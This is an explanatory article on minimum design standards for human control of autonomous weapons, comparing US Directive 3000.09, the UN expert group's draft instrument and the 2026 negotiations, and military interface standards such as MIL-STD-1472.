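# Minimum design standards for human control of military AI, including operator interfaces

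## What it means for a weapon to be controllable by design

A weapon is controllable to the degree that people can set limits on it, understand its state, and change or stop its behaviour in time. Many modern weapons use software to carry out part of an attack. In some, the software steers a missile towards a target that a soldier has picked. In others, it also finds the target and fires. The more of the attack the software carries out, the more a soldier's control depends on choices engineers made years earlier, such as which limits a user can set, what the screen shows and whether anyone can call off the attack. A minimum design standard would list the control features every such weapon must have, in terms an inspector could check.

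States have not agreed on what makes a weapon controllable by design. They discuss the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties that works by consensus. In November 2026 the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They gave a group of government experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding.

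### Four kinds of system

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, has been able since the early 1990s to detect an enemy radar by its emissions and destroy it. The person who launches it knows what kind of signal will trigger an attack, and roughly where, but not which radar it will hit or when. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. Existing ones generally run on simple, rule-based software, according to *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

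A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that explodes on its target. These versions could keep pursuing a selected target after the radio link failed, but a human pilot flew them until the final dive.

An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous, but its operator can watch it and halt engagements. Air-defence systems such as the American Patriot work this way because incoming missiles can leave too little time for a person to approve each shot. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the decision to a person. For example, the target-recognition software in some border sentry guns picks out people by itself, but the gun cannot fire until a human has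 verified the target and authorised the shot. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute survey, cited by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. Of these, 49 met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon and 50 used target recognition only as decision support.

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on its settings. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop", meaning someone who supervises and can step in. Just Security reports that, according to the company's chief executive in 2023, an operator still had to make the final decision on each target the drone found, which amounts to semi-autonomous use. If a standard based its duties on a weapon's category, a manufacturer could avoid them by changing a setting. It seems safer to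 base them on what the weapon is technically able to do.

An operator's selection can also become outdated. US rules allow an operator to select a group of targets, such as a particular formation of tanks. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The US definition doesn't settle whether the swarm may then search for the tanks one by one. Engineers have to decide this when they design the software, because it will do something when the swarm arrives.

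Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that the usual definition is too broad for most purposes because it covers both landmines and missile interceptors. They would keep a version of it as a base and add detail for each purpose. A design standard probably also needs a common base with detail added for each type of weapon, since an abort command that makes sense for an interceptor battery makes little sense for a buried mine.

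### Judgment, control and controllability

People in this debate conflate three ideas: human judgment, human control and controllability. Human judgment over the use of force is a person's decision about whether to attack, including whether the target is lawful and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. Human control is the influence a person actually has over a system in a particular attack. Controllability is a property of the weapon's design, present or absent before anyone uses the weapon in war.

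A weapon can have one form of human control and lack others. A commander may deliberate carefully before laying a minefield but be unable to recall the mines afterwards. An operator may have an effective abort button and still approve whatever the software proposes. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) warn in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of SIPRI and the ICRC, that such rubber-stamping can make a nominally remote-controlled weapon effectively autonomous.

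"Meaningful human control", the phrase that has dominated the diplomacy, is ambiguous. Article 36, a British campaign group, first used it in a 2013 report on UK policy, which called for such control over individual attacks. Many governments welcomed it as a basis for discussion at a UN meeting in May 2014. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted that people quickly dropped the reference to individual attacks, so the phrase could mean control over the weapon, its targeting functions or each strike. Some took it to require a person behind every decision to attack, while others thought a reliable and predictable design could provide enough control without anyone approving each target. The United States kept its own term, "appropriate levels of human judgment", which it deliberately left flexible.

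Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, feared that without a definition the phrase would become "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They broke it into three components:

- operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons;
- they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to know that the action is lawful;
- designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and operators have the training to control it.

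Designing weapons for human control has a precedent in US policy. In November 2012 the Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The directive listed failures in human-machine interaction among the causes.

Attention shifted further towards design over the following years. Governments that could not agree on what "meaningful" meant could still discuss time limits, displays and off-switches. Doubt also grew about relying on a human supervisor alone. In one passage, the ICRC called supervision with the power to intervene both an absolute minimum and "no panacea". ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the November conference, still used the older phrase, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control over the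 use of force".

Controllability is best understood as a precondition for control. An operator cannot fulfil an obligation to halt an unlawful attack if the weapon cannot receive the command. But there is a serious objection to relying mainly on design, since no feature can make an officer use it. Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules deal with human obligations and avoid "technological fixes", which date quickly. They add that human involvement early in a weapon's development cannot replace control measures at the point of use, though they also ask states to consider human control during research, development and acquisition.

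### Before, during and after an attack

Designers can build in control before a weapon is activated by limiting its area of operation, how long it operates, the types of target it can attack and the number of engagements. The most important limit is often the target profile, the set of sensor readings that will trigger an attack, such as heat, speed or a radar signature. A narrow profile that fits only tanks carries less risk than one that also fits trucks. Designers can also add a timer and a map of places the weapon must never strike. These measures don't capture everything that matters legally, because a vehicle or a person can gain or lose legal protection within moments, while a profile built on technical characteristics stays the same.

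Limits on a weapon's area of operation and running time mainly make it more predictable. The ICRC distinguishes predictability, which concerns how a system will perform in a given situation, from reliability, which concerns how often it fails. A weapon that never breaks down can still do something its user did not foresee, because its surroundings trigger the attack. A smaller area and a shorter running time make this less likely.

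During operation, control consists of monitoring, override and deactivation. The operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time and a working means of intervening, which may be a radio link or a physical switch. A weak link slows the weapon's response. Boulanin and colleagues put the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response at anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, and a stop command that takes minutes comes too late to stop a missile seconds from impact. Designers also have to decide what the weapon does when it loses communication with the operator (its lost-link behaviour). It might stop, return to a set area or destroy itself. Similar fail-safes can apply when a weapon strays outside its limits or malfunctions.

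After an attack, the weapon's records show what the sensors registered, what the operator saw, and which commands went out and when. Investigators can use them to tell a bad decision from a bad display, and engineers can use them to correct the weapon before its next use. The records also bear on what Horowitz and Scharre describe as the "accountability gap", the fear that nobody will be held responsible for deaths after a malfunction.

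Armed forces exercise one form of control largely outside the machine, by fencing off minefields and warning civilian ships and aircraft away from air-defence zones. But fences protected civilians from anti-personnel mines so poorly that in 1997 states adopted a treaty to ban the mines.

### What an interface contains

The human-machine interface is the set of displays, controls, alerts and procedures through which people and a system exchange information and commands. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes it as a loop of input and output. For example, an operator enters a target's coordinates, and the system returns its own coordinates with an estimate of the damage to civilians and their property. A good interface lets the operator see the system's status (observability), tell how it will behave (predictability) and influence it (directability).

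Human factors engineering, also called ergonomics, fits equipment to human abilities and limits, starting from the task. Puscas cites studies of reconnaissance drones in which operators wanted to "fly the camera" and had little interest in flying the aircraft, so the designers worked on interfaces that did not require operators to control roll, pitch and yaw directly.

Three terms from this field recur throughout the subject.

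**Situation awareness** is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For example, an air-defence officer has situation awareness when they see a new aircraft on the screen, understand that it threatens a convoy and foresee that it will be in range in four minutes.

**Workload** is the mental demand a task places on an operator. Following one drone is manageable; following six while answering the radio may not be. Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, robotics researchers whom Boulanin and colleagues cite, proposed a staffing rule:

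*N*<sub>h</sub> = *N*<sub>v</sub> + *N*<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here *N*<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, *N*<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and *N*<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the extra person is a safety officer. Two drones with one payload each would need five people. Anduril, by contrast, advertises teams of autonomous systems "under the command of a single human operator".

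**Automation bias** is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, without checking other evidence. For example, an operator might accept the label "hostile" on an aircraft even though the altitude reading beside it fits an airliner.

Many specialists whom Puscas cites doubt that interface design can reduce a weapon's complexity, and think it only hides that complexity from the user. In their view, an operator needs a sound mental model of the weapon before using it, and the standard would have to cover training as well as interfaces.

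### From a wish to a requirement

"The operator shall have meaningful control" is worded like an engineering requirement, but no tester could fail a weapon on it because it doesn't specify which operator, control over what, how much, or in what conditions. A usable requirement has four parts, shown here for the power to call off an attack, which is one small part of meaningful control. The numbers are invented for illustration.

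| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Shall" statement | What must be possible, and for whom | A trained operator shall be able to abort any engagement with one action at the main display |
| Measure | What the testers record | Seconds from that action until the weapon breaks off |
| Threshold | The pass mark | Two seconds or less in at least 95 of 100 trials |
| Test | The conditions | Ordinary crews, three hours into a watch, with a full screen and a degraded radio link |

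The 1907 Hague convention on sea mines, which UNIDIR cites as a precedent for time limits, permitted unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anyone who had one of these mines could test whether it met this requirement by timing it.

Each testable requirement covers less than the goal it serves. A weapon could pass the abort test every time while its operators never noticed that an engagement had gone wrong. Engineers therefore distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need in realistic conditions. Testing whether operators notice errors would take a second requirement. Testers might place protected vehicles among the targets and count how many attacks on them the crew stops. "Meaningful control" would become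 a list of such requirements, and somebody with authority would have to choose each threshold.

### From the requirement to the field

A requirement is effective only if it is kept through the whole process of buying a weapon. Military staff first write down what the weapon must do. The buyer then puts those requirements into a contract, and the company has no duty to build a feature the contract leaves out. In developmental testing, engineers check the weapon against its specification, which is mostly verification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it in conditions close to combat, which is mostly validation. Many states must also carry out a legal review of whether they can use the new weapon lawfully. The military then fields the weapon, with training and operating procedures.

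Boulanin and colleagues caution against treating such phases as a linear sequence in which each carries equal weight. They would start with the use of the weapon in a specific attack, work out what control that use requires, and then use the answer to guide development and testing. Machine learning complicates testing because a weapon that keeps learning in the field may come to differ from the one testers approved. Lundgren and Wood judge that such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing that lawful use requires.

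In the United States, a single policy, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies from design through acquisition and testing to use. Officials want to move faster. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to address an acquisition system that lags behind the technology. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that aims to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

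## What government directives and treaty drafts require of weapon design

The two documents closest to a published design standard for autonomous weapons are the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, and the draft instrument that the UN expert group has been negotiating in Geneva. Both have clauses on operating limits, interfaces and switching a weapon off, but neither sets a numerical requirement for any of them.

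### Directive 3000.09

Department of Defense policy requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase is as hard to test as "meaningful human control", but paragraph 1.2.a also sets more specific requirements.

The most concrete of these requirements is that testing must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time and area the commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

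Suppose a commander sends a drone to look for enemy radars in a ten-kilometre square for 40 minutes. When the time runs out, the drone must break off or request instructions, even if a radar is in view. To comply, it needs a clock, a way to determine its position despite jamming, and a default action for when nobody answers. If the radio link has failed, the drone cannot request instructions and must break off. Within the square and the 40 minutes, however, the clause allows it to keep attacking without a link.

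The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, if it lost communications, would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 text drops this requirement. A weapon designed to select and attack such targets after losing communications would now count as autonomous and may need approval from senior officials, but the directive doesn't prohibit it.

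The directive also lets the commander decide how long the weapon may operate and over how large an area. If the commander intends a week-long search for targets across a province, the weapon complies by staying within that week and that province.

The interface clause requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for instance by showing clearly which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

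The first part is the most useful to a designer, because testers can check for confusion over who is doing what. They could stop an exercise at random moments and ask operators what the weapon will do next without their input. The second part covers only the state of the system, and an operator needs to know more than that. A screen could meet this requirement by showing "armed, tracking, link good" without showing why the software had labelled a vehicle hostile, how certain the label was or how many seconds remained before impact. A separate clause requires that "relevant personnel" be able to understand, audit and explain the weapon's technology and data. These personnel could be engineers or investigators working long after the operator needed the explanation.

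The third part requires a clear procedure for deactivation but sets no time limit for it. The directive has stronger wording elsewhere. It applies the department's ethical principles for AI to weapons, and these require the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. The glossary defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. This definition is the closest the directive comes to a time limit. It has some force because certain defensive weapons are exempt from senior review only if they are operator-supervised, but the directive doesn't require autonomous weapons to be operator-supervised.

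The American directive allows for autonomous weapons and describes how officials may approve them. People often summarise American policy as keeping a human "in the loop", usually meaning that a person approves each attack, but the directive doesn't use that phrase or make such approval a rule of weapon design. The summary might still be true of how units use their present weapons.

The directive appears to recognize that its clauses need numbers. It tells the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, and the writing of concrete, testable requirements for the parts of a weapon that don't use AI. The same official oversees requirements for the AI parts with the department's chief digital and AI officer. The definition of failure likewise calls for reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" without giving a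 level. Delegating these decisions makes sense because no single figure would suit both a ship's gun and a drone that circles for an hour, but it means nobody can tell from the directive alone whether a given weapon passes.

The directive exempts mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any autonomous system that isn't a weapon system. The last exemption appears to cover much decision-support software. A program at a headquarters might propose hundreds of targets a day, but the interface clause would not apply to its screen unless the program was part of a weapon.

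### The order to revise it

Trump's memorandum of June 2026, known as NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth, quoting its aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and questioning whether anyone had properly analysed the risks of moving so fast (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He credited the existing directive with making sure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area, allow for termination and resist enemy manipulation.

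The senator asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

- how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that follows from the recommendations of decision-support systems;
- whether the department had assessed if adversaries might exploit autonomous-weapon incidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights;
- how it was balancing speed against manipulation designed to cause friendly fire or civilian harm;
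- what safeguards protected civilians in host countries;
- whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often;
- what staff it had assigned to reducing civilian harm, including in the office that runs its autonomous-warfare work.

These questions are mostly about consequences. None covers what would happen to the interface clause or the rule on time and area, although a revision could weaken either by changing a few words. If "will" became "should", or "obtain additional operator input" became "notify the operator", the weapon could continue where it now has to stop.

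The directive's January 2023 text is the latest published version found as of early December 2026. Just Security argued in July that its definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul.

Congress could write some of these requirements into law. The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, and can waive parts of it in urgent cases, but it would need Congress to change a statute. Arms Control Today reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, including provisions on human judgment, for the fiscal 2027 defence bill. The provisions would bind the department only once both chambers had passed the same text and it had become law.

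### The UN draft of December 2025

The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, has a status date of 18 December 2025. The group's drafts are provisional because, under its rules, nothing has consensus until everything does. The text uses three strengths of language, and most of its design clauses use the weakest.

The strongest requirements are prohibitions. One forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects in an attack, as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires. This affects design because a weapon with no timer, boundary or other means of limiting what it hits would be hard to use lawfully in a town, whatever its operator intended. The test depends on the circumstances, so the same weapon might be lawful in an empty stretch of sea.

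The draft then states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" and lists measures through which states *should* ensure it. Three of these measures directly concern design: limits on scale, mission parameters and deactivation. Other parts of the draft add recommendations on interfaces and automation bias.

States should limit the types of target a weapon can engage autonomously, as well as the number, duration and geographical scope of its autonomous engagements. They should also keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict its targets to military objects.

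**Mission parameters.** The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning during use. How much this rules out depends on the word "significantly", since a drone changes something both when it reroutes around a storm and when it adds trucks to a target list of tanks. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, records criticism of the word in January and complaints that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training.

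**Deactivation.** Operators should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it should have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" makes sense for a munition that can't receive a signal, but it also means that a weapon no human can stop would satisfy the clause if it eventually destroys itself. Self-destruction protects people who come across the weapon later, but not people in a vehicle it has wrongly targeted.

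**Interfaces and automation bias.** Under the UN draft, states should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", with guidance and training, to promote accountability and reduce unintended engagements. Under a separate paragraph, they should also prevent and mitigate automation bias as much as possible. This goes further than the American directive, which never mentions automation bias, but the draft names no measures. The draft also does not specify who must understand the interface, whereas the directive specifies trained operators.

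One mandatory provision applies directly to design, saying that states "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in the design, development and use of autonomous weapons. On a plain reading, this is only a duty to consider them. A design team could consider an abort command, record its reasons for leaving it out, and still comply. The duty might still be worth having because it would produce a document that a legal reviewer could question, even though it wouldn't ensure that the weapon had an abort command.

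Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the interface paragraph in March because it would help users understand how a weapon functions, which the coalition treats as a key part of meaningful human control. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement from the same day, the coalition asked for the measures on reviews, testing and automation bias to become legal requirements.

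### What changed in 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a new rolling text of 5 June 2026, a draft report of 7 July, a revised draft of 3 September and the final report. The group adopted the report on Friday, 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) dates the agreement to Saturday, 5 September. The dates probably differ because the chair stopped the clock on Friday evening, a diplomatic practice, so that talks could continue.

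The two unofficial machine transcripts of the last week's debates show how the design clauses changed. The first change, which helped controllability, was to the description of an autonomous weapon. In a United Nations transcript of the final evening, the chair explains that the group now described such a weapon by what it "is capable of" and had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. American policy instead defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is *intended* to engage. Under the UN wording, a manufacturer couldn't exempt a drone from the rules by declaring that customers would use it only with an operator choosing each target.

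The chair also addressed the scattered tanks. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, and it selects which objects in that category to attack, it still counts as autonomous. The American glossary makes much the same distinction, and the UN wording leaves the same gap once the tanks have scattered.

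The second change reordered "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". On an earlier afternoon that week, transcribed in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel welcomed the new order, saying the old phrase was easily read as continuous human control over a running system. Britain also supported it because human mechanisms are only one part of the controls a military applies. Norway called even the original wording a major concession. Pakistan feared that "control" without "human" before it could suggest a machine controlling itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended attaching "human" to both words.

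The inversion alone changes little for an engineer, since no test depends on it, but it does affect whose capacity the measures are supposed to protect. A geofence programmed at the factory and an operator's abort button are each a kind of control, and the new phrase is easier than the old one to satisfy with the geofence alone.

Third, the chair's text dropped the reference to the number of engagements, on the grounds that "scale of operation" already covered it. The ICRC, Nigeria, Norway and others asked for it to be restored. Norway pointed out that making a weapon seek new authorisation after a set number of engagements is a very practical way to keep it in line with what its commander decided. This may be the easiest limit in the draft to build and check, because a counter doesn't depend on satellite navigation and testers can see whether the weapon stops at the set number.

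The fourth change concerned mission parameters. The chair's version ruled out modifications by the weapon unless a human had carried out or authorised them. Israel proposed to rule out only modifications that would violate humanitarian law, arguing that lawful updates can happen within preset technical limits without a person involved at that moment. Testers could check the chair's version by trying to make the software alter its own target list, but to check Israel's they would need a lawyer to assess each alteration, and probably each battlefield. Türkiye accepted the human-authorisation clause on the understanding that a weapon could still navigate and protect itself within parameters a person had approved.

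The wording on legal reviews seems to have moved the other way, from "should" to "must". On the final evening, Türkiye listed the paragraphs that used "must", including the one on legal reviews, and recorded its view that they all only reflected obligations each state already had.

### Care or capacity

The dispute that week that mattered most for design was whether people must be able to act on their judgment after activating a weapon. The chair's text let humans exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would be lawful. Ireland wanted them to also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" throughout the system's operation.

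Singapore objected that this would amount to constant human control, which contradicts the idea of autonomy and would be impossible in practice. It gave the example of an air-defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Norway replied that the Irish wording meant only that whenever the law requires a fresh judgment because circumstances have changed, the person making that judgment must be able to apply it to the weapon.

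Pakistan distinguished most clearly between care, which is a standard of conduct, and capacity, which is an ability to act. If giving effect to a judgment means only that personnel act with care, a diligent commander has met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing".

Only the second can be a design requirement. Singapore's example is still a hard case for it, because an abort button is little use against a missile four seconds away. But the example shows that the required capacity has to vary with the time available, which a standard could allow. For the interceptor battery, it might mean being able to switch off automatic mode between salvos, or to exclude a sector where airliners are flying. A drone that searches for an hour leaves far more time to intervene, and there seems to be little reason to deny its operator a way to call it back.

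The ICRC took a middle position. It agreed that humanitarian law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but said that people must control the weapon's *effects* in a specific attack. It also noted that the clauses on limits and deactivation used the word "can", so they required that a user be able to do these things, but not that the user do them every time. On that reading, the clauses describe features the weapon must have.

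### The clauses compared

The table sets the American directive beside the December draft, whose wording is more specific on some points than the later versions.

| Subject | US directive (January 2023) | UN draft (December 2025) | Threshold stated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and area | Weapon *will* stay within the intended limits, or stop or ask the operator | States *should* limit duration and area | No. Commanders or states set the limits |
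| Number and type of targets | No general cap | States *should* limit both | No |
| Stopping the weapon | Interface *will* give clear procedures to deactivate functions | States *should* ensure timely deactivation and/or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | No. "Timely" has no definition |
| Interface | *Will* be understandable to trained operators and show system status and who does what | States *should* provide "understandable" interfaces | No |
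| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | No direct clause, though developers must retest changed software | *Should* not be significant without human intervention | No. "Significantly" has no definition |
| Automation bias | No clause | States *should* prevent and mitigate it | No |
| Explaining and auditing the technology | *Will* be possible for relevant personnel | No direct clause | No |
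| Unintended engagements | Developers *will* minimise failures, to "acceptable levels" | *Prohibited* to use a weapon whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | No. The directive gives the task to an under secretary |

The last column is empty because the UN measures set no maximum area or running time. The ICRC saw this as an argument in their favour. It told the group that the measures already leave states room to adapt them and so do not need to be weakened further.

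Weapons treaties can set numerical limits, however, as this same convention's 1996 amended protocol on landmines does. It requires that no more than 10 per cent of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines fail to destroy themselves within 30 days and that, with a back-up mechanism included, no more than one in 1,000 still work after 120 days. Negotiators could agree on those figures partly because a mine is a simple device whose main danger is that it stays active. Autonomous weapons vary too much for a single set of limits, but one might be possible for a narrower class, such as small drones that search for vehicles.

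### Britain and China

Britain's internal rule is broader. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, covers AI across the armed forces and not only in weapons. It directs project teams on how to apply the ministry's ethical principles, including human-centricity, understanding and reliability. In Geneva, Britain argued for much the same approach, in which controls accumulate over a weapon's life. It warned that focusing on one person's responsibility at one moment would miss the controls that come earlier. That is a fair point about operating limits, which have to be built in years beforehand, but a weaker one about the abort button, which is useful only at one moment.

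In a 2022 working paper for the UN group, China distinguished between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons. Unacceptable weapons have five characteristics: they are lethal, they operate without human control for the whole of their task, nobody can terminate them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they can develop beyond human expectations through learning. The impossibility of termination is a design criterion. But if a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost no weapon would qualify, and one with even a poor off-switch would fall outside the category. Acceptable weapons always stay under human control, which according to the paper means, among other things, that people can suspend them at any time. That is also a design criterion, though it sets no limit on how long the weapon may take to respond.

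### The Review Conference

The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do with the expert group's report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had described the report as a sufficient basis for treaty talks, but one that understated what the group had achieved. Before the group's last session, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states willing to negotiate from the draft, 66 of them parties to the convention. Jurist reported that by the middle of the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push.

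*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a detailed but partisan account by a treaty supporter, describes how the mandate shrank over the week. Early in the week, a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had clear majority support. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday afternoon it became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still called for negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three both were gone, and the group's mandate was to "elaborate" an instrument.

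Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. For a design standard, the result means that the clauses in the table may remain recommendations until at least 2028, and that any single state can stop this forum from making them binding.

### Binding rules or national ones

The case for binding rules starts from the fact that humanitarian law places its duties on states and people. The expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that some states see accountability gaps that new rules should close. Bangladesh said during the September debate that phrases such as "can limit" risk making essential safeguards optional. The ICRC argued that the measures reflect what militaries already do with existing weapons. If so, making them binding would require little change from careful states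 and would mainly constrain the others.

A national directive lasts only as long as the government wants it. In 2026, the United States wrote the most specific interface clause in either document, and within three months its president ordered a rewrite. This is another argument for a treaty, which would be slower to change, though a state could still refuse to join or could withdraw.

States that prefer national implementation also have a serious case. The United States and Russia maintain that existing law is enough, and the United States has consistently opposed fixed formulas for human control, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* describes. Israel argued in September that the law prescribes a result and that states should be free to choose how to reach it. Mandating one mechanism may suit some weapons and harm others. An abort link, for example, gives the enemy a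 signal to jam or imitate. Canada was more willing than Israel to keep the human-control language, but it also said that the measures should depend on context and were not cumulative obligations. National authorities can write detailed requirements and revise them as test results come in, which 128 governments working by consensus can't do.

This second case seems strong against universal numerical standards but weaker against binding duties. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Brazil made a related point in 2025. It defended "context-appropriate" control because the term lets requirements vary with the weapon, its environment and its mission, but it insisted that states still had to put the idea into practice. A treaty could require every state to set a maximum stopping time for each weapon, write it down and test against it, but let the state choose the figure.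 That would answer the objection about context, but it wouldn't satisfy governments that oppose any new obligation. Türkiye has already ruled out any reading that would make it share source code or training data.

Another objection, from people who want bans, is that design rules could legitimize weapons that nobody should build. A company might advertise a drone that hunts people as compliant because it has a timer and an understandable screen, and governments that had spent years negotiating such requirements might feel less pressure to prohibit it. The usual reply is to adopt both bans and design rules, with the bans first. The ICRC described this to the expert group as a layered response, in which states prohibit the systems that are hardest to control and restrict the rest. Its working paper for the final session, ICRC (2026), recommends keeping the draft's existing elements and adding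 a prohibition on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly.

The history of landmines partly supports each side. States agreed on the self-destruct figures in 1996 and adopted a ban on anti-personnel mines the following year, so design rules did not prevent a ban. But the United States, Russia and China accepted the design rules and did not join the ban, which left them with mines that met an agreed standard. The reply also depends on the bans staying in the text under negotiation, and in November the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were among the last to be deleted.

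## What engineering standards require of interfaces and safety functions

Military engineers already work to standards far more detailed than the American directive or the UN draft. The directive requires an understandable interface, while the engineering standards specify how tall the letters on a screen must be and how soon an error message must appear. Most of these standards apply to any military equipment, from trucks to missile batteries, and they contain much less on whether a person can stop a weapon in time.

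### Displays, alerts and switches

MIL-STD-1472 is the main American standard for the design of equipment that people operate. An earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (1999), says in its foreword that going beyond basic criteria for computer interfaces would limit designers too much. The current edition, MIL-STD-1472H, published as the Department of Defense's *Human Engineering* (2020), has hundreds of clauses on information systems. Astro UXDS's *MIL-STD-1472 Compliance* (2022) checks a kit of ready-made screen components for space software against those clauses one by one.

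The rule on legibility is easy to test. Letters and symbols must take up an angle of at least 2.9 milliradians at the greatest distance from which anyone will read them, and preferably 4.5. The height follows from the distance:

*h* = *d* × *θ*

Here *h* is the height of the letter, *d* the viewing distance and *θ* the angle in radians. At 70 centimetres, letters must be at least 2 millimetres tall and should be just over 3 millimetres. For an operator in a protective mask, the minimum angle doubles to 5.8 milliradians, which requires letters about 4 millimetres tall at the same distance.

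Some timing rules are equally specific. An error message must appear within 0.2 seconds of the system detecting the error. The computer must show a status message if it needs more than a second, and a progress indicator if it needs more than ten. Fire-control and command systems must also meet the maximum response times listed in a table.

These limits apply only to the operator's computer, however, so a console could display "abort sent" at once while the missile flew on. Two other clauses come closer to what an operator needs. One requires the system to show whether a process was completed or aborted. The other requires standard actions under time pressure to take no longer than on the equipment being replaced, including the system's response time. If crews could abort an attack in six seconds on the old launcher, they must be able to do so at least as quickly on the new one. This limits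 how long stopping a weapon can take, but the limit depends on how fast the old launcher was, and a new kind of weapon may have no predecessor.

The standard requires alert sounds to supplement visual signals and direct the operator to the right display. Critical information must not arrive only as text when workload is likely to be high. Whoever takes over a shift must be able to see which alarms are set. Aircraft designers have a separate standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-411F*, which sorts alerts into warnings, cautions and advisories. A drone that searches for targets would need similar sorting, so that an alert about leaving its permitted area stands out from one about its battery.

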